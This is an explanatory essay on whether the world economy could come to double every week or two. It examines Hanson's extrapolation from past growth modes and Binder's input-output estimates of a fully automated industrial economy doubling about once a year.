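# Could the world economy come to double every week or two? The forecast from past growth transitions and what it would require

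## What a doubling time is and how fast the economy has grown

The doubling time of an economy is the time its total output takes to double at its current rate of growth. The world economy's doubling time in 2026 is a little over two decades. It was roughly 900 years while most people farmed, and more than 200,000 years while they hunted and gathered. So the world has twice passed from one long period of fairly steady growth (a growth mode) to another in which output grew many times faster. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) estimated that if a third transition multiplied the growth rate by about as much as the earlier ones did, output would come to double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

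### The arithmetic

If output grows continuously at a rate g, then after a time t it has multiplied by e^(gt). Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

News reports usually give the growth over a whole year instead, which is a different number. An economy that grows by a fraction r over a year has a continuous rate of g = ln(1 + r). The two numbers are almost the same at 3% a year (0.03 against 0.0296) but differ a good deal at 100% (1 against 0.693). Some forecasts of fast growth use one and some use the other, so it is easy to make mistakes when comparing them.

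| Growth over one year | Doubling time | Output after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | about 224,000 years | 1.000003 |
| 0.08% | about 900 years | 1.0008 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.03 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 |
| about 6.7 billion % | 2 weeks | about 67 million |

The last row is the result of 26 doublings, since 2 to the power of 26 is 67,108,864. With one-week doublings, the yearly factor would be about 4.5 quadrillion. These factors are growth rates expressed per year, but an economy could grow at such a rate for only part of a year, and it might well hit some physical limit before the year was out. A two-week doubling time means growth of about 5% a day, which is a larger percentage than today's economy grows in a year.

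### Three eras

Nobody kept economic accounts for most of this history, so the long series start from estimates of population. Hanson's main source was *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), in which the economic historian Brad De Long multiplied population by an estimate of income per head. By Malthusian reasoning, better techniques before industry mostly fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before, so population is a fair stand-in for output. De Long later spelled out the evidence in a reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). A population with plenty of food and land can grow by 2.5% a year, but the world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. Most people must therefore have lived close to subsistence.

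Income per head must also be estimated, and methods differ. De Long extended backwards a relation from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubted that this relation held in earlier times and assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BC and before. The choice makes little difference to the early doubling times. In De Long's preferred series, income per head rises only from $92 in one million BC to $93 in 10,000 BC, so almost all the economic growth comes from population.

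The foraging era is the longest and the worst documented. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates its doubling time from population alone. Over about two million years, some 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans. That is a factor of 400, or between eight and nine doublings, so one took about 230,000 years. (The model in Hanson's paper gives 224,000.) De Long's figures start later and from a larger population, 125,000 people a million years BC, and imply a doubling time of just under 200,000 years. At these rates, output grows by about 0.02% over a seventy-year life. The ancient figures are rough, and Roodman works with a margin of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC. Such errors matter less over so long a span, because getting one end point wrong by a factor of two changes the count by only one doubling. But the average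 doesn't show whether growth was steady in between.

Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and in Hanson's model it becomes the larger part of the economy around 5000 BC, with a doubling time of 909 years. De Long's tables give a similar figure without any model. World output rises 115-fold between 5000 BC and 1500, which is nearly seven doublings in 6,500 years, or one every 950 years. Growth was about 250 times as fast as under foraging. These doubling times are averages, and growth varied between centuries. De Long's estimate for the year 200 is almost identical to the one for the year 1, and output falls by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300.

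The industrial era came in more gradually, over a few centuries. Hanson estimates that by the late twentieth century the economy was doubling about every 15 years, about 60 times as fast as in the farming era. De Long's preferred series matches this estimate, with output rising tenfold from 1950 to 2000, or doubling every 15 years. But that series includes a generous allowance for goods that did not exist in 1800, and his alternative series without the allowance gives a doubling time of nearly 18 years over the same period.

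Growth has been slower since then. Roodman notes that world product doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and in October expected 3.1% for 2026. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) gives the latest projection from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years. At 3.2% a year, the economy doubles in 22 years.

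This matters for the forecast because going from 22 years to two weeks would be a speed-up of about 570 times, well beyond either of the past transitions. Hanson gets to weeks by starting from 6.3 years, the doubling time that the model assigns to an industrial mode not yet fully in place. Applying the same past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to the growth rate of 2026 gives a doubling time of between one and four and a half months, which would still be astonishing but is longer than a week or two.

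Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a continuing debate over whether past growth divides into three eras or accelerated continuously. In the continuous view, more people have more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people. If unchecked, this acceleration would give hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

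### Output in money and output in things

So far "output" has meant value measured in money. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value added each year in producing goods and services, and long-run series such as Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) adjust it for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. World product is GDP for the whole human economy. To add steel to haircuts, statisticians weight each by its price. Which year's prices they use matters little while relative prices drift slowly, but it matters enormously when one large group of goods becomes a thousand times cheaper.

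Suppose an economy makes 100 machines and 100 haircuts a year, each selling for $1. Machine output then doubles ten times, to 102,400 a year, while the price of a machine falls by the same factor, to about a tenth of a cent. The number and price of haircuts stay the same. Valued at the old prices, total output has risen about 512-fold. Valued at the new prices, it has only doubled, because the original 100 machines are now worth about ten cents in total instead of $100. If statisticians continuously update the prices they use, roughly as they do in modern national accounts, they get a 32-fold rise. All three figures are valid measures of the same change in output.

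The historical series already has a milder form of this problem. De Long estimates that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per head since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary. Roodman leaves out this adjustment on the grounds that quality and variety also improved before 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

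Forecasts of very fast growth face the strong form of this problem. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks what would happen under full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines. Goods would then become exponentially cheap. Binder does not try to convert the result into GDP and instead forecasts physical output, measured in tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of robots. Binder argues that this measure is better because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it sells for.

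Binder's data are in dollars. They come from input-output tables, the official records of what each industry buys from every other industry, and the dollar entries stand in for physical quantities. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer series behind the article, warns against taking the dollar shares of different sectors too literally, since relative prices would shift. This matters little for the headline growth rate, because the calculation finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest together, and in that mix every industry grows at the same rate. If the output of everything doubles, total output doubles whatever weight each industry has. The weights do matter during the build-up to that state, because industries then grow at different rates. Robot production starts from almost nothing, while electricity, already a large industry, takes about four years to double.

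Physical output also leaves out much of what people pay for. Binder says the machine economy can grow just as fast whether or not machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But whether machines can replace them would make a large difference to GDP if most spending ended up on things machines had not made cheap.

So the forecasts are about different quantities. Hanson forecasts world product, a measure of value that his paper expresses as the number of people the output could support at subsistence. The IMF and the OECD forecast GDP. Binder's doubling times are for physical quantities, as is any estimate of how fast machines could copy themselves. Someone could consistently accept that the stock of machinery might double every year and still expect GDP to grow much more slowly.

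### Four positions

Hanson estimates a doubling time of weeks by extrapolating from the size of past jumps in the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum, he proposes that the next jump could come from machines able to do most human mental work, but his estimate would be the same if the cause were something else.

A second way to arrive at a doubling time of weeks is to look for a physical mechanism instead of using the historical record. This means estimating how quickly a replicator could copy itself. A replicator is a machine, or a whole set of factories, that can make a copy of itself from raw materials and energy. The estimate can draw on thermodynamics and on the organisms that reproduce fastest, both of which come up in Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*. An advantage of this kind of estimate is that people can check each part of it.

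Binder's own headline figure is about a year. It assumes full automation but otherwise keeps to the production methods of American industry in 2017.

The fourth position is that little changes. By Binder's account, most economists hold something like this view and expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else, and that this delays the large gains. The OECD's estimate, as reported by Xinhua, is smaller still. It expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, provided that people come to use AI more widely and intensively. If world growth rose by the full 0.6 points, the doubling time would fall from 22 years to a little under 19.

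## The forecast from past transitions: doubling every one to two weeks

Hanson extrapolated from a curve he fitted to two million years of world product. When he announced the work to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, and thought the transition might come within half a century or so. In the May 2000 version of the paper, his preferred fit gave a doubling time of a week or two.

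### Two million years in 54 numbers

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series, which includes a fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods since 1800. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on forty-year-old guesses from a single source. Hanson replaced these with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people around two million BC, from genetic evidence, and about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he entered at 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

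The evidence for steady growth through the foraging era, by far the longest of the three, is two early points and the population at the end. These roughly fit steady growth, since population doubles about every 220,000 years from the first point to the second, and about every 250,000 years from the second to the four million people of 10,000 BC. But if the half million belongs at either end of its possible range instead of the middle, population grows nearly twice as fast in one stretch as in the other. The geneticists whom Hanson cites claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period.

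The simplest way to join the eras is to treat world product as the sum of several terms, one for each growth mode, each growing at its own constant rate from the start. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for a very long time and then overtake all the others. Hanson chose the rates and starting sizes that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts the same in prehistory as in 1990. The best fit with four terms has doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson could not match the 58-year term to any era, and suspected that it served only to smooth the transition from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt.

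He reports an average error of 1.8% for this curve and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which also predicted infinite output in 2004. The percentages presumably refer to the logarithm of output, since a smooth curve could hardly stay within 2% of a series that falls by a fifth between 1100 and 1300. Most of the four-term curve's remaining error comes from slow swings that each last 500 to 1,500 years.

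### Sharp and gradual transitions

To get rid of the awkward fourth term, Hanson borrowed a formula that economists use to describe how well one input can stand in for another. Its name is constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the older mode, y is the newer one, and the power a sets how they combine. It is easiest to see what a does by working out how fast the combination grows. The growth rate turns out to be a weighted average of the two modes' own rates:

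growth rate = s × (rate of new mode) + (1 − s) × (rate of old mode), where s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

As y goes from much smaller than x to much larger, the weight s rises from near 0 to near 1, and the economy moves from the old growth rate to the new one. The power a determines how quickly this happens. With a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. With a very large, growth switches almost instantly when the new mode overtakes the old. As a approaches 0, s stays at one half and the transition never finishes. (Hanson describes this limit as x times y, in which the two growth rates add. The formula doesn't quite give that, but the transition never finishes in that case either.) If a is negative, the economy eventually grows at the slower mode's rate, however fast the other mode grows.

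Hanson's fit has three modes and two powers, with the growth of animal brains alongside for comparison:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output | CES power of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 (of brain size) | unknown |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | unknown |
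| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

With a power of 2.4, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three farming-era doublings. With a power of 0.094, the same shift towards industry takes about 430 years, long enough for nearly seventy doublings at the full industrial rate. Hanson attributes the difference to how the modes interacted. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging. Industry and farming supported each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better techniques.

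Hanson himself points out a difficulty with that reading. In the fit, industry overtakes the older mode only in 2020, so the old mode has to include a good deal of twentieth-century economic activity that was clearly not farming.

The model with three modes and two powers has eight fitted parameters, the same number as a plain sum of four terms, and its squared error is 8.5% smaller than the sum's. A lot depends on this slight advantage, because the plain sum gives forecasts that range from under three weeks to four years.

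### From 6.3 years to two weeks

The fitted curve is still rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. On that curve, growth should have kept speeding up, with a doubling time of about 13 years from 2000 to 2019. The actual doubling time was 19 years, or about 16 if De Long's allowance for new goods continued at its average pace.

From there the forecast takes one line of arithmetic. Hanson assumes that each new mode draws its speed-up from the same unchanging distribution, so that the past speed-ups are samples of what the next might be. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks. Dividing by 246, the speed-up from foraging to farming, gives 1.3 weeks. Dividing by 144, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives 2.3 weeks. The remaining figure, 2.1 weeks, uses the speed-up from animal brains to foraging. (The rounded numbers in the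 table give 2.2.)

That last speed-up compares the doubling time of the largest animal brain with that of the human population. Hanson put the largest brain's doubling time at 34 million years by combining palaeontological estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and that brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. He concedes that brain size isn't obviously a kind of world product, but he includes it because economic growth had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, which makes brain growth the relevant process before foraging. His April 2000 abstract includes brain growth as an earlier mode only with an "if".

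Leaving brains out does not change the range, because both ends of it, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, come from human history. But it leaves only two observations, and they are not independent because both depend on the farming doubling time. If output under farming actually doubled every 700 years instead of every 909, the first speed-up would be larger and the second smaller.

Hanson calls the result "remarkably precise", but the three figures could be close together by luck. Even if he is right that all speed-ups come from a single distribution, the next one has only an even chance of lying between the smallest and largest of three earlier ones. With two earlier ones, the chance is one in three. So his assumption supports a guess of "weeks" much better than a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

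### When it would come, and how suddenly

Hanson uses the same method to estimate the date, asking how much the economy grows in one era before the next begins. The answer depends on whether he compares world product at the end of an era with what the older modes alone would have produced by then, or counts how many times the leading mode doubled while it led.

| What stays similar between eras | If industry matches farming | If it matches foraging | If it matches brain growth |
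|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world product | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the leading mode | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The second row is easy to reproduce. Farming was the dominant mode of growth for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings, and 7.6 industrial doublings of 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, end in 2067. The first row includes two dates that had already passed when Hanson wrote. He doesn't treat these as refuting the method, since he is sampling from a distribution rather than predicting a year. But with results ranging from 1976 to 2120, the method supports little more than the conclusion that the next transition might come this century.

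Hanson also illustrated how a transition might look. The new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and combines with the industrial economy as gradually as industry combined with farming. In his example the transition starts in 2041, though he notes that a start in any other year would look much the same. In 2040 the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value, which nobody would notice. In 2041 it raises the rate by 6%, as if growth of 3% a year had become 3.2%. By 2047, if nothing limits growth, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

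A gradual transition could happen this fast because it requires few doublings. The table has about 26 from the start of foraging to the year 2000, and at 2.3 weeks each, 26 doublings take 14 months. For most of the six years in Hanson's picture, the new mode is still too small to matter much.

To check the model, Hanson refitted it using only the data up to 1900. The refitted model gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full series. But it had industry overtaking the older mode in 2060 instead of 2020, and it forecast that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concludes that the method predicts growth rates better than timing.

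But the check starts with industrial growth already under way, so it does not test whether the method can predict a growth mode that has barely appeared. Someone applying the same rule in 1700, knowing only the growth of brains, foraging and farming, would have divided 909 years by 150 and by 246 and forecast a doubling time of about four to six years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, but the economy's fastest actual doubling time was 15 years, two and a half to four times longer than the forecast.

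### A week to a month

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum gives the forecast in rounder numbers. He applies the past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to a doubling time of about 15 years, and puts the next doubling time at "from a week to a month". But those inputs actually give a range of about three weeks to three months.

Reaching a doubling time of about a week requires starting from the fitted 6.3 years, which the article leaves out. The same speed-ups then give 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, close to what Hanson wrote. But the lower speed-up of 60 comes from comparing farming with the observed 15 years. If the industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, that speed-up was about 144. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives both accounts, with speed-ups of about 60 and about 150. Using observed growth throughout gives three weeks to three months, and using the fitted curve throughout gives 1.3 to 2.3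 weeks.

According to the article, each past transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. The article estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, in proportion to its speed, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A transition like the one to farming would be even more abrupt.

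Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, repeats the forecast with a less precise doubling time. It predicts that within a century or so, growth will change, over five years or less, to a mode in which the economy doubles every month or faster. A reader objected in the comments that it is hard to hold anyone to a prediction with a century to run. Hanson proposes testing the model on the past instead. If foraging was a single mode, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near its full speed about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites supporting archaeological finds, including evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites.

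These finds are evidence against a sudden leap in behaviour, but they don't measure growth, so they are only weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. They are also hard to reconcile with the fit of 2000, in which the change from foraging to farming was the sharp transition, nearly complete within a few thousand years. The blog post instead spreads that change over almost a hundred thousand years and makes it about as smooth as the rise of industry. If the blog post is right, the power of 2.4 is wrong and is no longer evidence that transitions can be abrupt relative to the new doubling time.

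### What Hanson claims

Hanson says the forecast holds only if history is a sequence of exponential growth modes, a new transition would change the growth rate about as much as the old ones did, and a faster mode is possible. He grants that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits on its size or growth rate, in which case there would be no faster mode to forecast.

Hanson's confidence has varied from draft to draft. In May 2000 he thought that, given the first two conditions, the world would "likely" see a very dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the later version that Cold Takes quotes, he wrote only that the world "could" see such a change, but he gave a doubling time of two weeks or less. In his abstract for the PDF edition, he wrote that the past record "weakly" suggests a doubling time measured in days. The 2008 article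 opens by saying that Hanson expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he complained on his blog that this was too bold. His last draft had said that one "may" follow, and that it would be as dramatic as those two.

He thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. He points out that even a growth mode with a doubling time of two years would produce twenty doublings in forty years. He also does not expect an endless series of ever faster modes.

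Hanson suggests that new growth modes may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may produce more attempts to find them. In either case, a new mode should already be growing at roughly its eventual rate on a small scale before it noticeably affects world product. He found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He therefore tentatively suggests that the industrial mode is fundamentally a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists.

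This account gives no reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks rather than two months or two years. Hanson bases the two-week figure only on the sizes of the earlier jumps. He admits that it is hard to see in much detail how an economy could grow so fast, and the formal models of machine labour he mentions in the paper suggest doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

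The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the figure to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the prospect of machines that far surpass human minds. In the first chapter, he repeats Hanson's three doubling times and concludes that another transition of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom also estimates that a few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and today it needs ninety minutes. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because a larger economy adds a fixed amount sooner even if its growth rate stays the same.

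Bostrom places little weight on this extrapolation. He suggests that people who find the growth curves persuasive may consider how hard it is to imagine the economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. But he says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not need the extrapolation, and he argues for it on other grounds.

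## The case for doubling about once a year: machines that build machines

The forecast of about a year, unlike Hanson's, starts from a particular cause, which is full automation.

### Workers as a product

Factories can make machines much faster than a country can raise and train people to run them. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this limits growth today. He estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. But extra capital is of little use without extra workers, so growth has to come mainly from innovation.

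A textbook formula shows how the limit works. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%, but the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Before long, investment does little more than cover the replacements. Rich economies are near this point. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

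Under full automation, workers are one more thing that factories make. Robots and chips count as capital, so doubling the capital doubles the output (leaving natural resources aside for now). Economists call this the AK model after its formula, Y = AK, where A is the yearly output from one unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, it grows at the rate

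g = sA − d

and this rate doesn't fall as the economy gets bigger. Suppose a year's output is worth 90% of the capital that made it, half of that output goes into new capital, and 5% of the capital wears out. Then the economy grows at 40% a year, with no new inventions at all. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not bring it about alone.

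Automation doesn't have to reach every job. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this kind of growth depends mostly on work in the heavy-industry trades, not on most services or even research. People might still have to do some industrial tasks for a while. If they had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of people.

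Hanson thinks an AK economy could plausibly double every month or so, but his post gives no calculation for this figure. The doubling time depends on A, which is easy to overestimate from a single factory. A machine shop may make machines worth as much as its own equipment within months, but it buys steel, parts and electricity from other firms, and their capital has to double too.

### Counting the whole supply chain

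The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this count. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. A simple economy with two industries shows how it works.

Suppose the only capital is a general-purpose machine. Working in a steel mill, it makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Working in a machine shop, it makes two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. With 100 machines to start with, growth depends on how the economy divides them:

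| Machines in mills | Machines in shops | Steel per year | New machines per year | Net growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 400 tonnes | 40 (steel runs short) | 0.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 tonnes | 100 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 tonnes | 40 (shops run short) | 0.3 |

The even split is the best one, so the von Neumann growth rate of this economy is 0.9 a year, and it doubles in about nine months. Adding up the machine time behind each new machine gives the same rate. Each new machine takes half a year of one machine's time in the shop and half a year in the mill, or one machine-year in all. So each machine yields one new machine a year, less the tenth that wears out.

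Now suppose that every machine needs an operator. If the operators are people and there are only 100 of them, any machines beyond the hundredth stand idle and growth stops. If the operators are robots, and a robot takes a tenth as much steel and shop time as a machine and lasts as long, then a new machine and its robot together take 1.1 machine-years to build. Building the robots lowers the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.81 a year and lengthens the doubling time from nine months to ten.

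With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A is now a table of how much of each good each industry uses up per dollar of output. D holds the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B holds the capital each industry needs. The equation requires the output of every good to cover what production uses up, what wears out, and what goes into new capital when everything grows at the rate g. A theorem about matrices of this kind guarantees a single highest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

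### American industry with robots in place of workers

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to the United States. Binder combines the official input-output tables for 2017, which give 398 sectors, with government figures on each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Binder also adds roads, water systems and public power plants, since private industry depends on them, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The paper sets consumption and exports to zero. One weakness is that the capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder has to give each detailed sector the capital-to-output ratio of its broad industry.

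The method has a decent record in ordinary times. Binder mentions that in 1945 its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, projected America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But projecting five years ahead for an economy with a familiar structure is a much easier test than this one.

Replacing the workers takes two extra sectors, one for robots and one for computing. Binder prices a mass-produced robot body at $30,000 and assumes that it works around the clock, doing the work of about four full-time employees. For the computing sector, Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020 of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers.

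The growth rate also depends on how many hours the machines run. In the table, "emergency" operation means round-the-clock staffing, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic breaks for maintenance. The last row is a theoretical limit in which the machines never stop.

| How hard plants run | Growth rate with free labour | With robot and computing costs | With those costs ten times higher | Doubling time at central costs |
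|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity on current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder's central rate is the 0.79 in the third row (0.788 before rounding), a doubling time of ten and a half months. A robot economy would probably grow somewhat faster than that, since robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews.

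At the central cost estimates, robots and computing hardly matter, making up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. In the table, a tenfold rise in their cost lengthens the doubling time in emergency operation from ten and a half months to eighteen, which contradicts Binder's claim in the later article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The computing cost is also very uncertain, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder has accepted in discussion that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects such costs to fall quickly.

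In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from under 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%. Most consumer industries would drop out of the calculation, because nothing they make is used to build more capital.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables, and excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their figures. The remaining rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means a doubling time of 1.3 years. The coarser tables also give 0.54 for the United States, a little below the 0.61 from the detailed ones.

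### Ore, fuel, delays and consumption

These rates are for an economy in which mines stay as good as they are now, new factories start work the moment their parts exist, and nobody consumes anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes these assumptions one after another:

| Cumulative adjustments | Growth rate, emergency operation | Doubling time | Growth rate, every hour of the week | Doubling time |
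|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Twice the capital needed in mining and fuel extraction | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Production lags of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

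Metals are a small problem. Iron and aluminium are abundant, and they meet most of a growing industrial economy's need for metal. Copper is harder to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. By the time the economy had grown tenfold, new ore would contain roughly 0.15%, close to the point where copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock and take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy to extract. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses if the cables and motors are somewhat bigger. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

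Fuel matters more, because building a capital stock five times the size of today's by current methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion remain. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. So Binder also works out growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on clean electricity. At the costs projected for 2030, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the solar rate is only 0.37. Binder accepts that four hours of storage is not enough to make solar power reliable.

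This weakens the headline figure of about a year, which applies to an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels. The table's third row, which is supposed to cover both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, has a rate of 0.70. But the explicit models of a clean grid give 0.45 to 0.50, which means doubling in about 17 to 18 months before any production lags. Binder concedes this in the later article, putting the doubling time for an economy that gives up fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

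The last row depends on how much of their output the machines' owners would choose to reinvest, which can't be read from a production table. If they reinvested half, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months, and the goods available for people to consume would double at the same rate. Binder considers half a low guess, because a country or company that saved less than its rivals would soon fall far behind them.

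### Better recipes, including old ones

The analysis so far assumes that every industry uses its 2017 methods, with robots in place of people. But firms chose those methods when labour was expensive, interest rates were low and workers needed workspace. Binder next asks how fast the economy could grow if firms could choose again from all the methods that exist or have existed.

The safest change is to remove whatever serves only the human workforce. Companies rent offices, buy lunches, run payroll departments and put cabs on their diggers, and a factory without people needs none of this. Dropping it raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. (The starting figure of 0.68 already includes production lags, which Binder now estimates industry by industry on the assumption that robot crews build as fast as the best current projects.)

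Bringing every plant closer to the standard of the best would add less than the gap between plants suggests. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Part of the remaining gain comes from saving labour, which is already cheap in this economy.

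Cheaper and less durable capital could matter more. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billion-fold over the machine's life, so the machine does nearly all of its useful work when it is a negligible part of the capital stock. A flimsier machine that is ready sooner would be better. How far this can go depends on the engineering, since a foundation still has to hold up its building. Binder's upper limits come from the AI model Claude's judgment of how much each type of capital could shrink, not from measurements.

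Industries could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the current wage, which makes it worthwhile to use many more robots per machine. The size of this effect is a guess, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and Binder has to extrapolate from those results to a fall of more than 90%.

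Older production methods provide a check on that guess, since past industries did use more labour and less capital. If labour is assumed to be free, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill of 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it tied up less capital for each tonne of steel. Needing more workers was a disadvantage when people had to do the work, but with cheap robots the saving in capital would matter more.

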